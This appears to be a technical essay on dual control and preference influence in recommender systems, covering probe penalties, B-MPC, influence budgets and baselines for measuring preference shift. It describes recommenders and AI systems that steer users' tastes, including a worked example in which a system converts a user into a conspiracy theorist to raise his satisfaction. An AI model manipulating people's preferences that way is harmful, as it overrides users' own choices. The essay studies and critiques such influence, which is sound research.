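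The scalar model shows how the penalty affects the size of a probe. As before, a probe of size u reduces the variance of the service's belief from 1 to 1/(1 + u²). The entropy of a Gaussian belief is half the natural logarithm of its variance, plus a constant, so the information gain is

0.5 ln(1 + u²)

Natural logarithms give the gain in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The gain keeps growing with the size of the probe, so without a penalty the service would choose the most extreme music it had.

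The next table subtracts three different penalties from this gain. Two are proportional to the size of the probe, and so to displacement, which is 0.1u. The third is 10 times the squared displacement, or 0.1u². All the numbers are calculated from the model, and nobody has tested these penalties on people.

| Size of probe, u | Information gain | Minus 0.3\|u\| | Minus 0.45\|u\| | Minus 0.1u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
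| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 0.22 | −0.38 | −0.18 |

With a penalty of 0.3|u|, the best probe has size 3, and any probe smaller than about 0.76 is worse than none. A cautious service that tried a very small probe would influence the listener and learn almost nothing. With a penalty of 0.45|u|, no probe is worthwhile. With the squared penalty, the best probe has size 2, and smaller probes are still better than none.

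### Why the shape of the penalty matters

The information gain from a small probe of size u is about u²/2, so halving the probe cuts the gain to about a quarter. A penalty proportional to the probe's size falls only by half, so it always exceeds the gain when the probe is small enough. A squared penalty also falls to a quarter, so whether small probes are worthwhile depends on the penalty's weight. For large probes, the gain grows only logarithmically, and both kinds of penalty eventually exceed it.

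As a result, increasing the weight on a proportional penalty shrinks the best probe only to about 1.98, at a weight of 0.40 per unit of u, after which the best probe drops straight to zero. Under a squared penalty, the best probe shrinks smoothly, from 2 at a weight of 10 on squared displacement to 0.5 at 40 and zero from 50 upwards. If the penalty grew with the cube of displacement, some small probe would be worthwhile at any weight.

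The choice between no probing, small probes and large ones depends partly on a judgement about people. A proportional penalty is the same for ten small shifts in a listener's taste as for one shift ten times the size. A squared penalty is ten times as large for the single shift as for the ten small ones combined. Someone who thinks that small changes in taste are harmless but large ones are not will prefer the squared penalty. We cannot determine from the model which penalty is right, or how many nats of information justify a given displacement.

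A squared penalty on each probe separately can still allow a large total displacement. Suppose the listener's taste also changes on its own, which adds 0.05 to the variance of the service's belief every evening. Under the proportional penalty of 0.3|u|, the service plays a probe of size 3, waits ten evenings until it is uncertain enough to probe again, and then plays one of size 2.7. Under the squared penalty, after its first probe, it plays one of size 1 every evening. If all these probes are jazz, ten evenings of the small probes raise her taste by 1.0, compared with 0.27 for the single probe of size 2.7. The squared penalty works as intended only if it applies to the total displacement.

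The service also has to know the influence coefficient, b, to calculate any of these penalties. If b is 0.2 rather than 0.1, the best probe drops from 3 to zero under the proportional penalty and from 2 to 0.5 under the squared penalty. A service that underestimates b will therefore probe too much, and the experiments on people do not estimate b to within a factor of two.

Information and influence conflict less sharply in some models. Under biased assimilation, an item that the listener is indifferent to doesn't change her preference, and with two features it is also the most informative item to play. An item at 45 degrees to her preference changes it the most and is only half as informative. A service with a rough estimate of her taste could therefore refine it by playing items it expects her to be indifferent to, though she might not enjoy them much.

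Scoring one question at a time works well when preferences are fixed. Bıyık and colleagues show that thirty questions chosen this way provide at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence of ten. Their proof, like the proof of their stopping rule, requires that earlier questions never make a later one more informative. This condition fails when a service wants to learn b, because it takes two responses to provide any information about b. If the service scored each question only by what its answer would reveal about b, every first question would have zero gain and a positive penalty, so the service would never ask one. To account for the value of a first question, it has to plan at least two steps ahead.

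## Controllers that plan for both learning and influence

Two steps are enough to see what planning ahead changes. A controller applies one input, observes one response, and then applies a second input, which is its only chance to use what it learned. In their 2025 paper, Sattar and colleagues solved a case of this problem exactly. The state in their system moves as it does in the scalar model, but the response has an extra term:

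y(t) = (C0 + C1 u(t)) x(t) + v(t)

The number in brackets is the measurement's sensitivity, or how strongly the response depends on the state. C0 is the sensitivity when the controller does nothing, as when a listener searches unprompted, and C1 is the sensitivity added by each unit of input. The scalar model has C0 = 0 and C1 = 1.

### A Kalman filter that depends on the input

Write c for the sensitivity C0 + C1u, S for the variance of the controller's belief, and R and W for the variances of the measurement noise and the process noise. After each response, the Kalman filter computes

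new estimate = a × old estimate + b u + gain × (response − predicted response)

gain = a c S / (c²S + R)

new variance = a² S R / (c²S + R) + W

Here the input sets the sensitivity c, which determines the variance, whereas in the textbook problem c is constant and the controller's inputs don't affect the variance. In the scalar model, where one probe of size 1 halved the variance, a sensitivity of 0.1 would reduce it by only 1%. At a sensitivity of zero, the response would not change the filter's estimate.

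The filter is still exact. Once the controller has picked an input, c is a known number and the belief stays Gaussian, so no other method could get a better estimate from the same data. Separation fails because the controller's inputs determine how good the data are, and a controller that treats its estimate as the true value ignores this.

Engineers often approximate a nonlinear system with a linear one around the current estimate, solve the resulting problem, and repeat. Sattar and colleagues point out in their 2026 tutorial that this doesn't help here, because the system is already linear for any fixed input. The procedure stops after one round and returns the same controller that ignores learning.

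### The cost of the first input

In the numerical example from the 2025 paper, a = 0.9 and b = 1. The initial state has mean 0.1 and variance 2, the measurement noise has variance 0.09, and the process noise has variance 0.01. The objective is to minimize the sum of the squared states and squared inputs over all steps, which means keeping the state near zero with small inputs.

As in Feldbaum's method, the calculation starts at the end. If the state x were known before the second input, the best input would be the u that minimises u² + (0.9x + u)², which is u = −0.45x, with a cost of 0.405x². The controller has only an estimate of x, so it uses −0.45 times the estimate, and an estimation error of e adds 0.405e² to the cost. Each unit of variance that remains at this point therefore adds 0.405 to the expected cost.

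The first input costs u² directly. It also moves the next state, whose square costs 1 + 0.405 = 1.405 per unit, and it determines how much variance remains. Collecting everything that depends on u gives

f(u) = 2.405u² + 0.253u + 0.0295 / ((C0 + C1u)² + 0.045)

The first two terms are the cost of control. The last is the cost of uncertainty, and it shrinks as the sensitivity moves away from zero in either direction. (The paper lists its coefficient β as 0.126, but that is β already multiplied by the prior mean of 0.1. The figures here use the formula in its proof.)

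When C1 = 2.405 and C0 = 0.126, the standard controller, which estimates first and then acts as if the estimate were exact, minimises the first two terms by choosing an input of about −0.05. The sensitivity at that input is 0.126 − 0.126 = 0, so the controller's own choice makes its measurement uninformative.

| First input | Cost of control | Cost of uncertainty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.248 (optimal) | 0.085 | 0.111 | 0.196 |
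| −0.053 (standard controller) | −0.007 | 0.656 | 0.649 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.484 | 0.484 |
| 0.143 (optimal) | 0.085 | 0.111 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.728 | 0.016 | 0.744 |

The standard input is a local maximum of the cost, so a small change in either direction would reduce it. Even doing nothing gives a lower cost. At either optimum, the part of the cost that depends on the first input falls from about 0.65 to 0.20. The total falls by only about 9%, from 4.98 to 4.52, because most of it comes from the large initial variance, and the controller can't reduce that part in two steps.

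The value of C0 in this example makes the failure as bad as possible. If C0 were 3, the loss from uncertainty at the standard input would be below 0.004, and probing would gain almost nothing. With C0 at 0.126, the failure doesn't depend on finely tuned noise. The standard input remains a local maximum until the measurement noise variance is about 35 times as large as in the example, and by then the measurement would be of little use anyway.

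The two optimal inputs are on opposite sides of the standard one and score equally on the controller's objective. If the state were a listener's taste for jazz, one input would mean playing her some jazz and raising her taste by 0.14, while the other would mean playing the opposite and lowering it by 0.25. The listener might prefer one of these changes, even though the objective rates them equally.

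Sattar and colleagues also prove that the optimal input is not, in general, a straight-line function of the estimate. Nobody has a formula for it beyond two steps. In their 100-step simulation, the standard controller's inputs shrank towards zero near the end, when little time was left for an input to have a useful effect. The measurements weakened as the inputs shrank, and the filter lost track of the state.

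### Planning over beliefs

For longer problems, Choi, Dean and Sattar (2026), in *Dual Control of Linear Systems from Bilinear Observations*, propose an approximation that they call B-MPC. It is a form of model predictive control, in which a controller plans a limited number of steps, carries out only the first, and then plans again. The B stands for belief, because each plan covers the variance as well as the estimate. The controller repeats these steps:

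1. Start from the current estimate and covariance, and pick a trial sequence of inputs, for example 15 of them.
2. Predict how the estimate would move if every future response exactly matched its prediction, and use the filter's equations to predict how the covariance would change.
3. Add up the cost of the whole sequence, counting the square of the predicted estimate, the predicted variance and the square of each input.
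4. Adjust the sequence by gradient search to lower that total.
5. Apply the first input of the best sequence found, observe the real response, and update the belief with the filter.

Learning enters the calculation in the third step. The expected square of an uncertain state is its squared mean plus its variance, so an input that makes later estimates more precise lowers the planned cost. A controller that planned with the estimate alone would not account for this benefit.

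Assuming that responses match their predictions makes the calculation manageable, but it also makes learning look more valuable than it is. A measurement tells the controller where the state is, but the controller still needs an input to bring the state closer to zero, and that input adds to the cost. The plan leaves out this correction and treats the variance as gone. In the two-step example, a B-MPC plan covering both steps would choose a first input of about −0.34, when the better of the two inputs on that side is −0.25. Even with the best possible second input, the cost would be 0.24, compared with 0.20 at the optimum and 0.65 for the standard controller. The approximation gets most of the benefit but probes too hard. An engineer would probably accept that, but when the system is a person, the excess probing influences them for no benefit.

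### Tests on synthetic systems

Choi and colleagues tested B-MPC on two synthetic systems, each with six hidden states and three inputs. They generated one at random. The other consists of three independent position-velocity pairs, where each input acts as a force and also makes the position easier to measure. In the main tests, the controllers could observe almost nothing unless they applied an input (C0 had a scale of 0.01).

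B-MPC was compared with the standard controller and with a version of it that plans over the same limited number of steps as B-MPC. All three faced the same noise in each of ten 300-step runs.

| System | Controller | Cost of the state | Cost of inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | 124.67 | 2.38 | 127.05 |
| Random | Standard, limited planning | 124.68 | 2.38 | 127.06 |
| Random | B-MPC | 87.06 | 18.57 | 105.64 |
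| Position and velocity | Standard | 876.22 | 53.93 | 930.15 |
| Position and velocity | Standard, limited planning | 875.05 | 56.14 | 931.20 |
| Position and velocity | B-MPC | 422.64 | 146.30 | 568.94 |

B-MPC reduced the total cost by 16.9% in the random system and 38.8% in the other. Sattar and colleagues report a reduction of close to 40% in their 2026 tutorial, but they credit it to the same paper, listed under six authors as Cao et al. (2026), so the tutorial doesn't independently confirm the 38.8% figure.

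The limited-planning version did no better than the standard controller, so the gain came from including the covariance in the plan. Choi and colleagues also computed what B-MPC would have done at each point in a run of the limited-planning controller. The limited-planning controller's inputs stayed near zero, where it could observe little, while B-MPC's would have been more spread out. The two differed most when the belief was most uncertain.

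Choi and colleagues call the increase in input cost slight. It is modest relative to the total cost, but the input cost itself rose almost eightfold in the random system and 2.7-fold in the other. Because input cost is a sum of squares, typical inputs, which would be the probes if the system were a person, were about 2.8 and 1.6 times as large.

The advantage shrinks when inputs are heavily penalised, when the controller can observe a lot without acting, or when the state quickly returns to zero on its own. Choi and colleagues varied the input penalty and the size of C0, and for each setting they chose the planning length that suited B-MPC best, which slightly favours B-MPC. B-MPC also takes much longer to compute because it recalculates the covariance for every trial sequence.

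The gradient search may also stop at a poor plan. In the position-and-velocity system, starting the search from the standard controller's plan sometimes gave much worse results than starting from random inputs. The two-step example suggests that this happens because the standard input can be a local maximum, where the slope is zero, so a search that starts exactly there never moves.

Choi and colleagues don't guarantee that B-MPC keeps a system stable, and according to the tutorial, nobody yet knows how to design a controller that is guaranteed to keep these systems stable. B-MPC also requires knowing the system's matrices in advance. For a listener, that would mean knowing how each kind of song affects each of her tastes.

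It also relies on Gaussian beliefs, which fit badly if, for example, a listener probably either loves jazz or hates it. Bayer, Ben Naamia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control*, derive conditions that an optimal controller must satisfy for more general beliefs, and approximate the solution by simulating many possible states. Their model has separate controls for moving the state and for measuring it, whereas each song in the scalar model does both. If an assistant could ask a question that didn't influence the answerer, it would have a separate control for measuring, and much of the conflict between learning and influence would go away.

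### Steering a listener towards indifference

All of these controllers are designed to bring the state to zero, which for a person's taste means indifference. In the two-step example, the second input is −0.45 times the estimate, so a listener with an estimated taste for jazz of 2 would get an input of −0.9, which means the opposite kind of music.

B-MPC cut the cost of the state from 876 to 423 by steering more accurately, and better estimates were useful only for that purpose. If the controller were applied to people, the same 39% improvement would mean it was better at changing them.

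The obvious repair is to replace the square of the state with the square of the displacement, d, from her baseline, taken here as the course her taste would have followed without the probes. In the scalar model, the displacement follows its own equation:

d(t+1) = a d(t) + b u(t)

It starts at zero and includes neither the listener's taste nor the process noise. Her love of jazz no longer adds to the controller's loss, so the controller has no incentive to steer her away from it.

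The service also no longer has a reason to learn anything. If a and b are known, it can calculate the displacement from its own records without any information about what she likes. Uncertainty mattered before only because it made steering less accurate. Without steering, the best policy under this objective is never to play anything.

So the objective also needs a term for being useful. Suppose that each evening, after her response, the service picks something for her on the basis of its estimate, and that its loss is the squared gap between the pick and her taste. On average, that loss equals the variance of its belief. The new objective is then

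sum over evenings of (variance + weight × displacement²)

Choosing the weight is a value judgement. With a weight of 25 and the usual a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best probe for a single evening has size 1, which leaves a variance of 0.5 and causes a displacement of 0.1. Playing jazz and playing its opposite are equally good.

Over two evenings, a service that considered only one evening at a time would play a probe of 1 and then one of −1.37. A service that planned both together would play about 1.25 and then −1.5. Its first probe can be stronger because the information is still useful on the second evening and the second probe will reverse most of the displacement. The planned pair leaves her 0.025 below her baseline, and the service's variance is 0.21. The total loss is 1.00 for the planned pair and 1.04 for the unplanned pair, so planning helps slightly here.

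Neither the variance nor the displacement depends on her responses, so the service can fix the whole sequence of probes in advance and use her responses only to choose its picks.

That convenience depends on assumptions that could easily fail. The plan treats the picks as harmless, but a recommended song that she plays is also a probe. If the pick were the probe, with the same weight of 25, even a service that knew her taste exactly would play her only 80% as much jazz as she wanted on the first evening. The plan also assumes that b is known. If b had a standard deviation of 0.1 around its mean of 0.1, the expected squared displacement would double, and the best single probe would drop from 1 to 0.64.

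A mistake about the form of the influence would be worse. The planner alternates between opposite songs because their effects cancel in the linear model. Under biased assimilation those effects add up, so the planner would estimate almost no shift in her preferences while steadily pushing them in one direction.

Recommender researchers have proposed objectives of this kind. Lankireddy and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal that recommenders estimate their own effect on users and use those estimates to avoid undesirable shifts. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* compares the usual reward, the rating, with the alignment between a person's current and initial preferences. If the service knows the initial preference and has a rich enough set of items, it can keep the total shortfall in alignment growing only logarithmically with the number of recommendations.

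### Certainty gained by making people alike

Even with a penalty on displacement, the variance term rewards the service for being certain about a person's current preference, regardless of how it became certain. This flaw causes no trouble in the linear model. There, two people who receive the same probes move by the same amount and stay as different as they would have been anyway, so a probe can reduce the variance only by revealing something about their preferences.

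Under biased assimilation, a probe can also reduce it by narrowing the differences between people. In the earlier example, with a step size η of 0.1, 20 plays of one jazz item moved the listener from 30 degrees away from the item to 4.9 degrees. A second listener who started 60 degrees away on the same side would end at 14.4 degrees, so the gap between the two would shrink from 30 degrees to 9.5.

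Suppose the service has one of these two listeners but doesn't know which, and it discards every response. Before the first play, its belief about her preference has a standard deviation of 15 degrees. After the twentieth, the standard deviation is 4.8 degrees, and the variance has fallen by 90%. The service still gives each listener a probability of one half, so it has become much better at predicting what she wants without learning anything about her.

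A service trying to learn a listener's original preference should do so early, because responses become less useful as plays accumulate. At the start, the two listeners would rate the item 0.87 and 0.50. After 20 plays they would rate it 0.996 and 0.968, a difference about 13 times smaller. With the same noise, the service would need roughly 170 times as many responses to tell them apart. Errors also grow when the service works backwards from the current preference to the original one. For the listener who started at 30 degrees, an error of 1 degree after 20 plays corresponds to about 5 degrees at the start.

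The ratings approach a perfect score for both listeners, so they don't show that the listeners' preferences have changed. Alignment with the initial preference does show the change, falling from 1 to 0.91 for the first listener and 0.70 for the second after 20 plays. If the plays continue, it approaches 0.87 and 0.50, the ratings the listeners would have given the item before hearing it.

### Which preference to estimate

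The remedy for all these problems is to score the service on its uncertainty about the person's baseline preference, which is what she would want now if the service had never probed her. By definition, probes cannot change this baseline, so they can reduce the uncertainty only by providing information. The service therefore no longer improves its score by making people alike.

The service still needs her current preference to choose tonight's song. It can estimate that preference by adding its estimates of the baseline and the displacement, but it should record the two separately so that it doesn't treat a taste it induced as one she already had.

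In the scalar model with a = 1 and no process noise, estimating both is straightforward. Her response is

y = u × (baseline + b × sum of earlier probes) + noise

Because the service knows which probes it chose, this equation is linear in the two unknowns, the baseline and b, and a Kalman filter can track both. Suppose the service starts with a standard deviation of 1 for the baseline, expects b to be 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and uses 20 probes of size 1.

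| Probes | Uncertainty about the baseline | Uncertainty about current taste | Uncertainty about b | Expected displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jazz | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 2 |
| Jazz and its opposite in turn | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0 |

(The uncertainties are standard deviations after the twentieth response, calculated from the model.)

Alternating gives the better estimate of what she wants and leaves her preferences where they were. It gives almost no information about how suggestible she is, but the service doesn't need that here, because the effects of its probes cancel whatever the value of b. Estimating b accurately would require shifting her preferences. In this model, then, learning her baseline changes her less than learning b would, and the baseline is also the more appropriate thing to learn.

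With real people, the service couldn't rely on the effects of opposite probes cancelling out, so it would need at least a rough idea of its influence to work out the baseline. It could never check its estimate for any one listener, because it can't observe what she would have come to like without the probes. It could only check the average across listeners, by leaving a randomly chosen group alone and seeing what they come to like.

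## Defining and measuring an influence budget

The objectives in the last section penalize displacement, so a service could still move a listener's taste a long way if it learned enough by doing so. An influence budget instead sets an upper limit on the change. A limit such as "Don't change her taste by more than 0.5" can't be checked until the service's operators choose a baseline to compare her taste with, a measure that combines all the changes in her taste into one number, a time period, and an estimator, which is a procedure for finding out how far her taste moved.

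A complete budget might allow a music service's songs to shift a listener's taste for jazz by at most 0.5 over a year, compared with what it would have been without the service. That baseline would be estimated from a randomly chosen group who go without the service.

The choice of period matters most when influence doesn't fade. Suppose a service has a monthly budget of 0.5 and measures each month's influence from the listener's taste at the start of that month. With a = 1, it could move her taste by 6 in a year without exceeding its budget. With a = 0.95, only 21% of a displacement is left after 30 evenings, so under the same monthly pushes her total displacement would level off at about 0.64.

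### Three baselines

Suppose a listener starts the year indifferent to jazz. Her friends raise her taste for it by 1, and the service's songs add another 0.5. If the service had picked songs at random, the songs would have added 0.4, because its catalogue contains a lot of jazz.

| Baseline | Baseline at the end of the year | Her displacement from it |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial preference | 0 | 1.5 |
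| The course without contact | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The course under random recommendations | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The initial preference is the easiest baseline to estimate, since the service can use her early responses. But measuring from it counts her friends' influence as the service's. To keep her within 0.5 of where she started, the service would have to play her music that moves her away from jazz until it had undone half the change her friends caused.

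The definition of displacement used so far compares a listener's preferences with the course they would have taken without contact with the service. That course can't be observed for any one listener. It is also vague, because without this service she might have used a rival one or listened to the radio. In *Constructive Alignment*, a theoretical paper on limiting AI influence, Kanwal and Tran (2026) suggest that the right comparison depends on the setting. For an educational assistant, it might be a human tutor.

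The random baseline makes the service look almost harmless here, although the songs shifted her preference by 0.5. The best-known proposal for measuring preference shifts nevertheless uses this baseline.

### Four measures

Write d(t) for the displacement at step t. Four ways to reduce its whole course to one number are:

- Final displacement: the size of d at the end of the period.
- Largest displacement: the greatest size that d reaches at any time.
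- Total path length: the sum of the sizes of all the movements, d(t+1) − d(t).
- Root of summed squares: the square root of the sum of the squared movements.

The next table applies them to the scalar model with a = 1 and b = 0.1.

| Probes | Final | Largest | Path length | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 jazz songs of size 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 10 jazz songs, then 10 opposites | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.45 |
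| Jazz and its opposite in turn, 20 songs | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.45 |
| One jazz song of size 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Final displacement leaves out any change that the service later undoes. The listener in the second row spent weeks with a taste she wouldn't otherwise have had, and she may have bought concert tickets during that time. Path length counts undone changes as much as lasting ones, so it is the same for the first and third rows. The root of the summed squares is also the same for those two rows, but it is useful when the probes are random. If each song is equally likely to be jazz or its opposite, it equals the standard deviation of the final displacement.

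When a is below 1, the listener's preferences also move as a displacement fades, and path length would count this recovery as the service's influence. Counting only the pushes, b u(t), avoids this.

### Predicting a new recommender's influence

The most detailed estimator comes from Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted to predict how a recommender would shift users' preferences before anyone used it. They tested their predictions only on simulated users, because the test required knowing users' true preferences.

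Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, as is each item, and she engages more with items closer to her preference. At each step she picks one item from a mix called a slate, and is more likely to pick an item that suits her or makes up more of the slate. The slate also changes what she expects to see in future, and her preferences gradually shift towards ones that would make the expected items more rewarding. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule for preference change from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences. They also designed the simulation so that the recommender can increase engagement by shifting preferences. Users start near 130 degrees, but their choices are less random near 80 degrees and much less random near 270, and predictable users engage more.

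The recommender can record only the slates it shows and the choices users make, not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 records of slates and choices, each ten steps long, to learn how preferences change. From a user's history, the network outputs a probability distribution over her next preference. An assumed choice model converts that distribution into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the actual picks. In principle, different beliefs about her preferences could predict the same choices, but this caused no problems in the simulation.

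These records contained much more excitation than most services could offer. For half of them, a program chose at random among slates that each concentrated on one kind of content. For the rest, it showed an even mix of all kinds 80% of the time and a random concentrated slate the other 20%.

The effect of a new recommender is predicted by letting it interact with the network. In each round, the recommender produces a slate, the network simulates a choice, and both are added to the history. The average over many runs is the predicted course of preferences. A second version infers what an existing user originally liked and then simulates how her preferences would have developed under a different recommender. Its estimates were somewhat less accurate.

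Next, the designers compare the predicted course with "safe shifts", courses they trust not to be especially harmful. Carroll and colleagues use two: the user's initial preference held constant, and the course her preference takes under random recommendations. They calculate how well the items she picks under the new recommender suit her actual preference, subtract how well those items would suit the safe one, and add up the differences over time.

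They call the result a distance, but it can be zero when preferences are far apart. An item at 0 degrees suits preferences at 30 and −30 degrees equally well. If a recommender moved someone from one of these preferences to the other while she picked only that item, the measure would be zero. A budget based on it would limit changes in how well certain items suit her, which aren't the same as changes in what she wants.

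Finally, they trained recommenders with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts. In practice, the penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores, which rate the chosen items by the user's current preference, her initial preference and the preference she would have under random recommendations. The short-term recommenders consider only the next step, while the long-term ones use reinforcement learning to maximise the total over many steps. Training and scoring both used the true simulated users, and the results below are averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

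| Recommender | Current preference | Initial preference | Preference under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement and drove users towards one small region of the circle. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value according to their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, though a company would probably disagree.

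A real service would have to rely on the learned network for both training and scoring. When Carroll and colleagues tried this, the penalised long-term recommender still scored higher, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network estimated these sums at 15.15 and 7.17, so it ranked the two correctly but greatly overestimated the harmful, unpenalised one. It put that recommender's score against random recommendations at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. Such an error matters little for choosing between two recommenders but would matter a great deal for enforcing a budget, because the estimate was furthest off for the recommender that changed people's preferences most.

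### Random recommendations as the reference

Carroll and colleagues would have preferred a baseline that shows how preferences develop in someone who can see and process all available content, with no recommender selecting a small part of it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they used a random baseline instead. Random slates at least aren't chosen to serve the recommender's objective, and they don't mislead the user about what is available.

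The argument works well in their simulation. The "random" recommender in fact shows the same even mix of everything at each step. Simulated users expect an even mix from the start, so these slates don't change their expectations. The users' preferences still drift, mostly towards 80 degrees, but calling that drift natural is reasonable in a model where the recommender can influence users only through their expectations.

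The random baseline is less reasonable for real listeners, because hearing a randomly chosen song may also change what they like. Under this baseline, a service that only explored would have no influence by definition. The displacement that random probes cause in the scalar model would count as natural, and so would the indifference they eventually cause in Lankireddy and colleagues' model. This is especially awkward for a dual controller, because the influence of its exploration phase, when it experiments on people, would not be counted.

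The random baseline is more practical because a service can run it and collect data from the people who receive random recommendations, while people who stay away from the service leave no data. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) reuses data from a field experiment of this kind, in which the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN spent seven days showing visitors three items chosen uniformly at random and recorded the clicks of 1,374,327 visitors. The site was not studying preference shifts, and a week of clicks provides little information about them.

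A service could use both groups, relying mostly on listeners who receive random songs and giving a smaller group without the service the same short listening test at the end. The difference between the two groups' results would show how far the random songs alone had changed people's preferences.

### A budget of zero, and budgets above it

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses inaction as the baseline. It defines a system as influencing a person if the system makes any course her preferences could take more or less likely than if it did nothing. The paper then compares eight objectives for a system whose user's preferences can change.

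In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. A system that maximises his satisfaction, judged by his preferences at each step, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that uses his initial preferences will not convert him, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one.

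Scoring outcomes by a person's initial preference doesn't always protect that preference, either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one. A system that scores his life by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this changes what he wants. The penalty in the 2022 paper includes the same type of score, so it too could reward moving someone away from her initial preference.

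One of the eight objectives sets an influence budget of zero, because it allows a system to satisfy people's current preferences only if those preferences develop exactly as they would if the system did nothing. In most of the examples, the only policy that met this objective was to do nothing, just as a music service penalised only for displacement would never play a song. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. They also assumed that the system knows how people's preferences change, but they acknowledge that real systems would have to learn this and that inaction can be hard to define.

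Kanwal and Tran allow some influence but propose limiting it with a numerical budget B for the total over a period and a separate cap at each step. They measure influence at each step as the distance between the average preference under the system and the average under a reference policy, and B limits the sum of these distances. This sum is a fifth measure of influence, and it grows the longer a displacement lasts. A displacement of 0.1 that persists for 100 evenings uses 10 units of the budget, while one that the service reverses the next evening uses 0.1.

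Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it actually limits the largest displacement. With a cap of 0.5, a service could move a listener from 0.5 above her baseline to 0.5 below it in one evening. A more serious weakness is that the cap compares only averages. A policy that tosses a coin and then makes a listener either love jazz or hate it has the same average as one that leaves her indifferent, so it would use none of the budget. The 2024 definition would count this as influence because it compares probabilities and not just averages. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the size of the budget, the reference policy or how to measure preferences.

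In two theoretical papers, the user controls the budget. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who notices her opinion drifting can click less. If she gradually gives up the service, her opinion returns to its original position. She can also reduce her clicking just enough to keep long-run drift below a tolerance she has set. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to social networks and finds that adjusting this way limits expected drift better than a fixed policy when everyone else is passive. This approach requires the user to know what she would have thought without the service.

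*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that limits harm rather than displacement. It balances clicks against the consumption of harmful content, accounting for how recommendations change users' interests. In tests on partly synthetic film data, its policies produced more clicks and less harmful consumption than the alternatives. A service might find harm easier to define than displacement, but limiting harm would not stop it from changing people's harmless tastes.

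A limit on the amount of preference change can't determine which changes are acceptable. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible change from manipulation and argue that people have preferences about their own preferences and about how they come to have them. A listener who asks for help learning to love jazz may welcome a displacement of 2, but may object if autoplay moves her by 0.5 while she is doing the dishes. A budget makes most sense as a limit on influence that the person hasn't asked for.

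### Recent measurements on people

Studies of people have had to choose a baseline too, and it affects what their results mean. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people before and after a month of daily AI use whether they would rather share a personal matter with an AI or a human. The share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (The number of participants and the conditions match the four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues, so this is probably a new analysis of the same experiment.)

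That comparison uses the initial preference as the baseline, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed during the month. The study also compared groups randomly assigned to different conversation topics. Among people assigned personal conversations, the share choosing a human fell by 10.3 percentage points. Their odds of choosing a human at the end were 44% lower than in the group assigned non-personal conversations, after adjusting for initial preference and for whether they used text or voice. The comparison between groups is better evidence of influence because of the random assignment. However, it measures the effect of personal conversations with an AI relative to non-personal ones, so a budget based on it would treat the effect of non-personal conversations as zero.

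*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured the value priorities of 200 people, 50 in each of four conditions, before and after conversations with language models. It reports a temporary shift towards personal concerns. If the shift is temporary, the choice of measure also matters, because the final displacement a month later might be zero even though the largest displacement was not.

Recommender logs usually allow only a weaker measurement. *MEMOIR* (2026) scores how much each user's behaviour drifts from one time window to the next, using item categories, average ratings and the share of items that are new to the user. These scores show that behaviour changes a lot and help the system adapt to those changes, but like a fitted trend, they can't show whether the recommender caused them.

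### The experiment that the budget needs

A service needs the influence coefficient, b, to turn a budget into a limit on songs. It can learn b only by changing people's preferences itself or by finding people whose preferences something else has changed. A licensing dispute that removes all jazz for a month offers the second option, because it affects listeners regardless of how their tastes were developing. Listeners who stop playing jazz on their own are a worse comparison, because they may already have been tiring of it.

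In the simplest deliberate experiment, the system plays each person the same unit probe on two evenings. In the scalar model with a = 1, the first response is x plus noise and the second is x + b plus noise. Subtracting the first from the second removes the person's taste, x, and leaves b plus the noise from both responses, which has a total variance of 2. The average over N people therefore has a standard error of √(2/N). To get a standard error of 0.02, a fifth of the assumed b of 0.1, the experiment needs 2/0.0004 = 5,000 people. Each of them will end up 0.2 from their baseline, because each probe moves them by 0.1.

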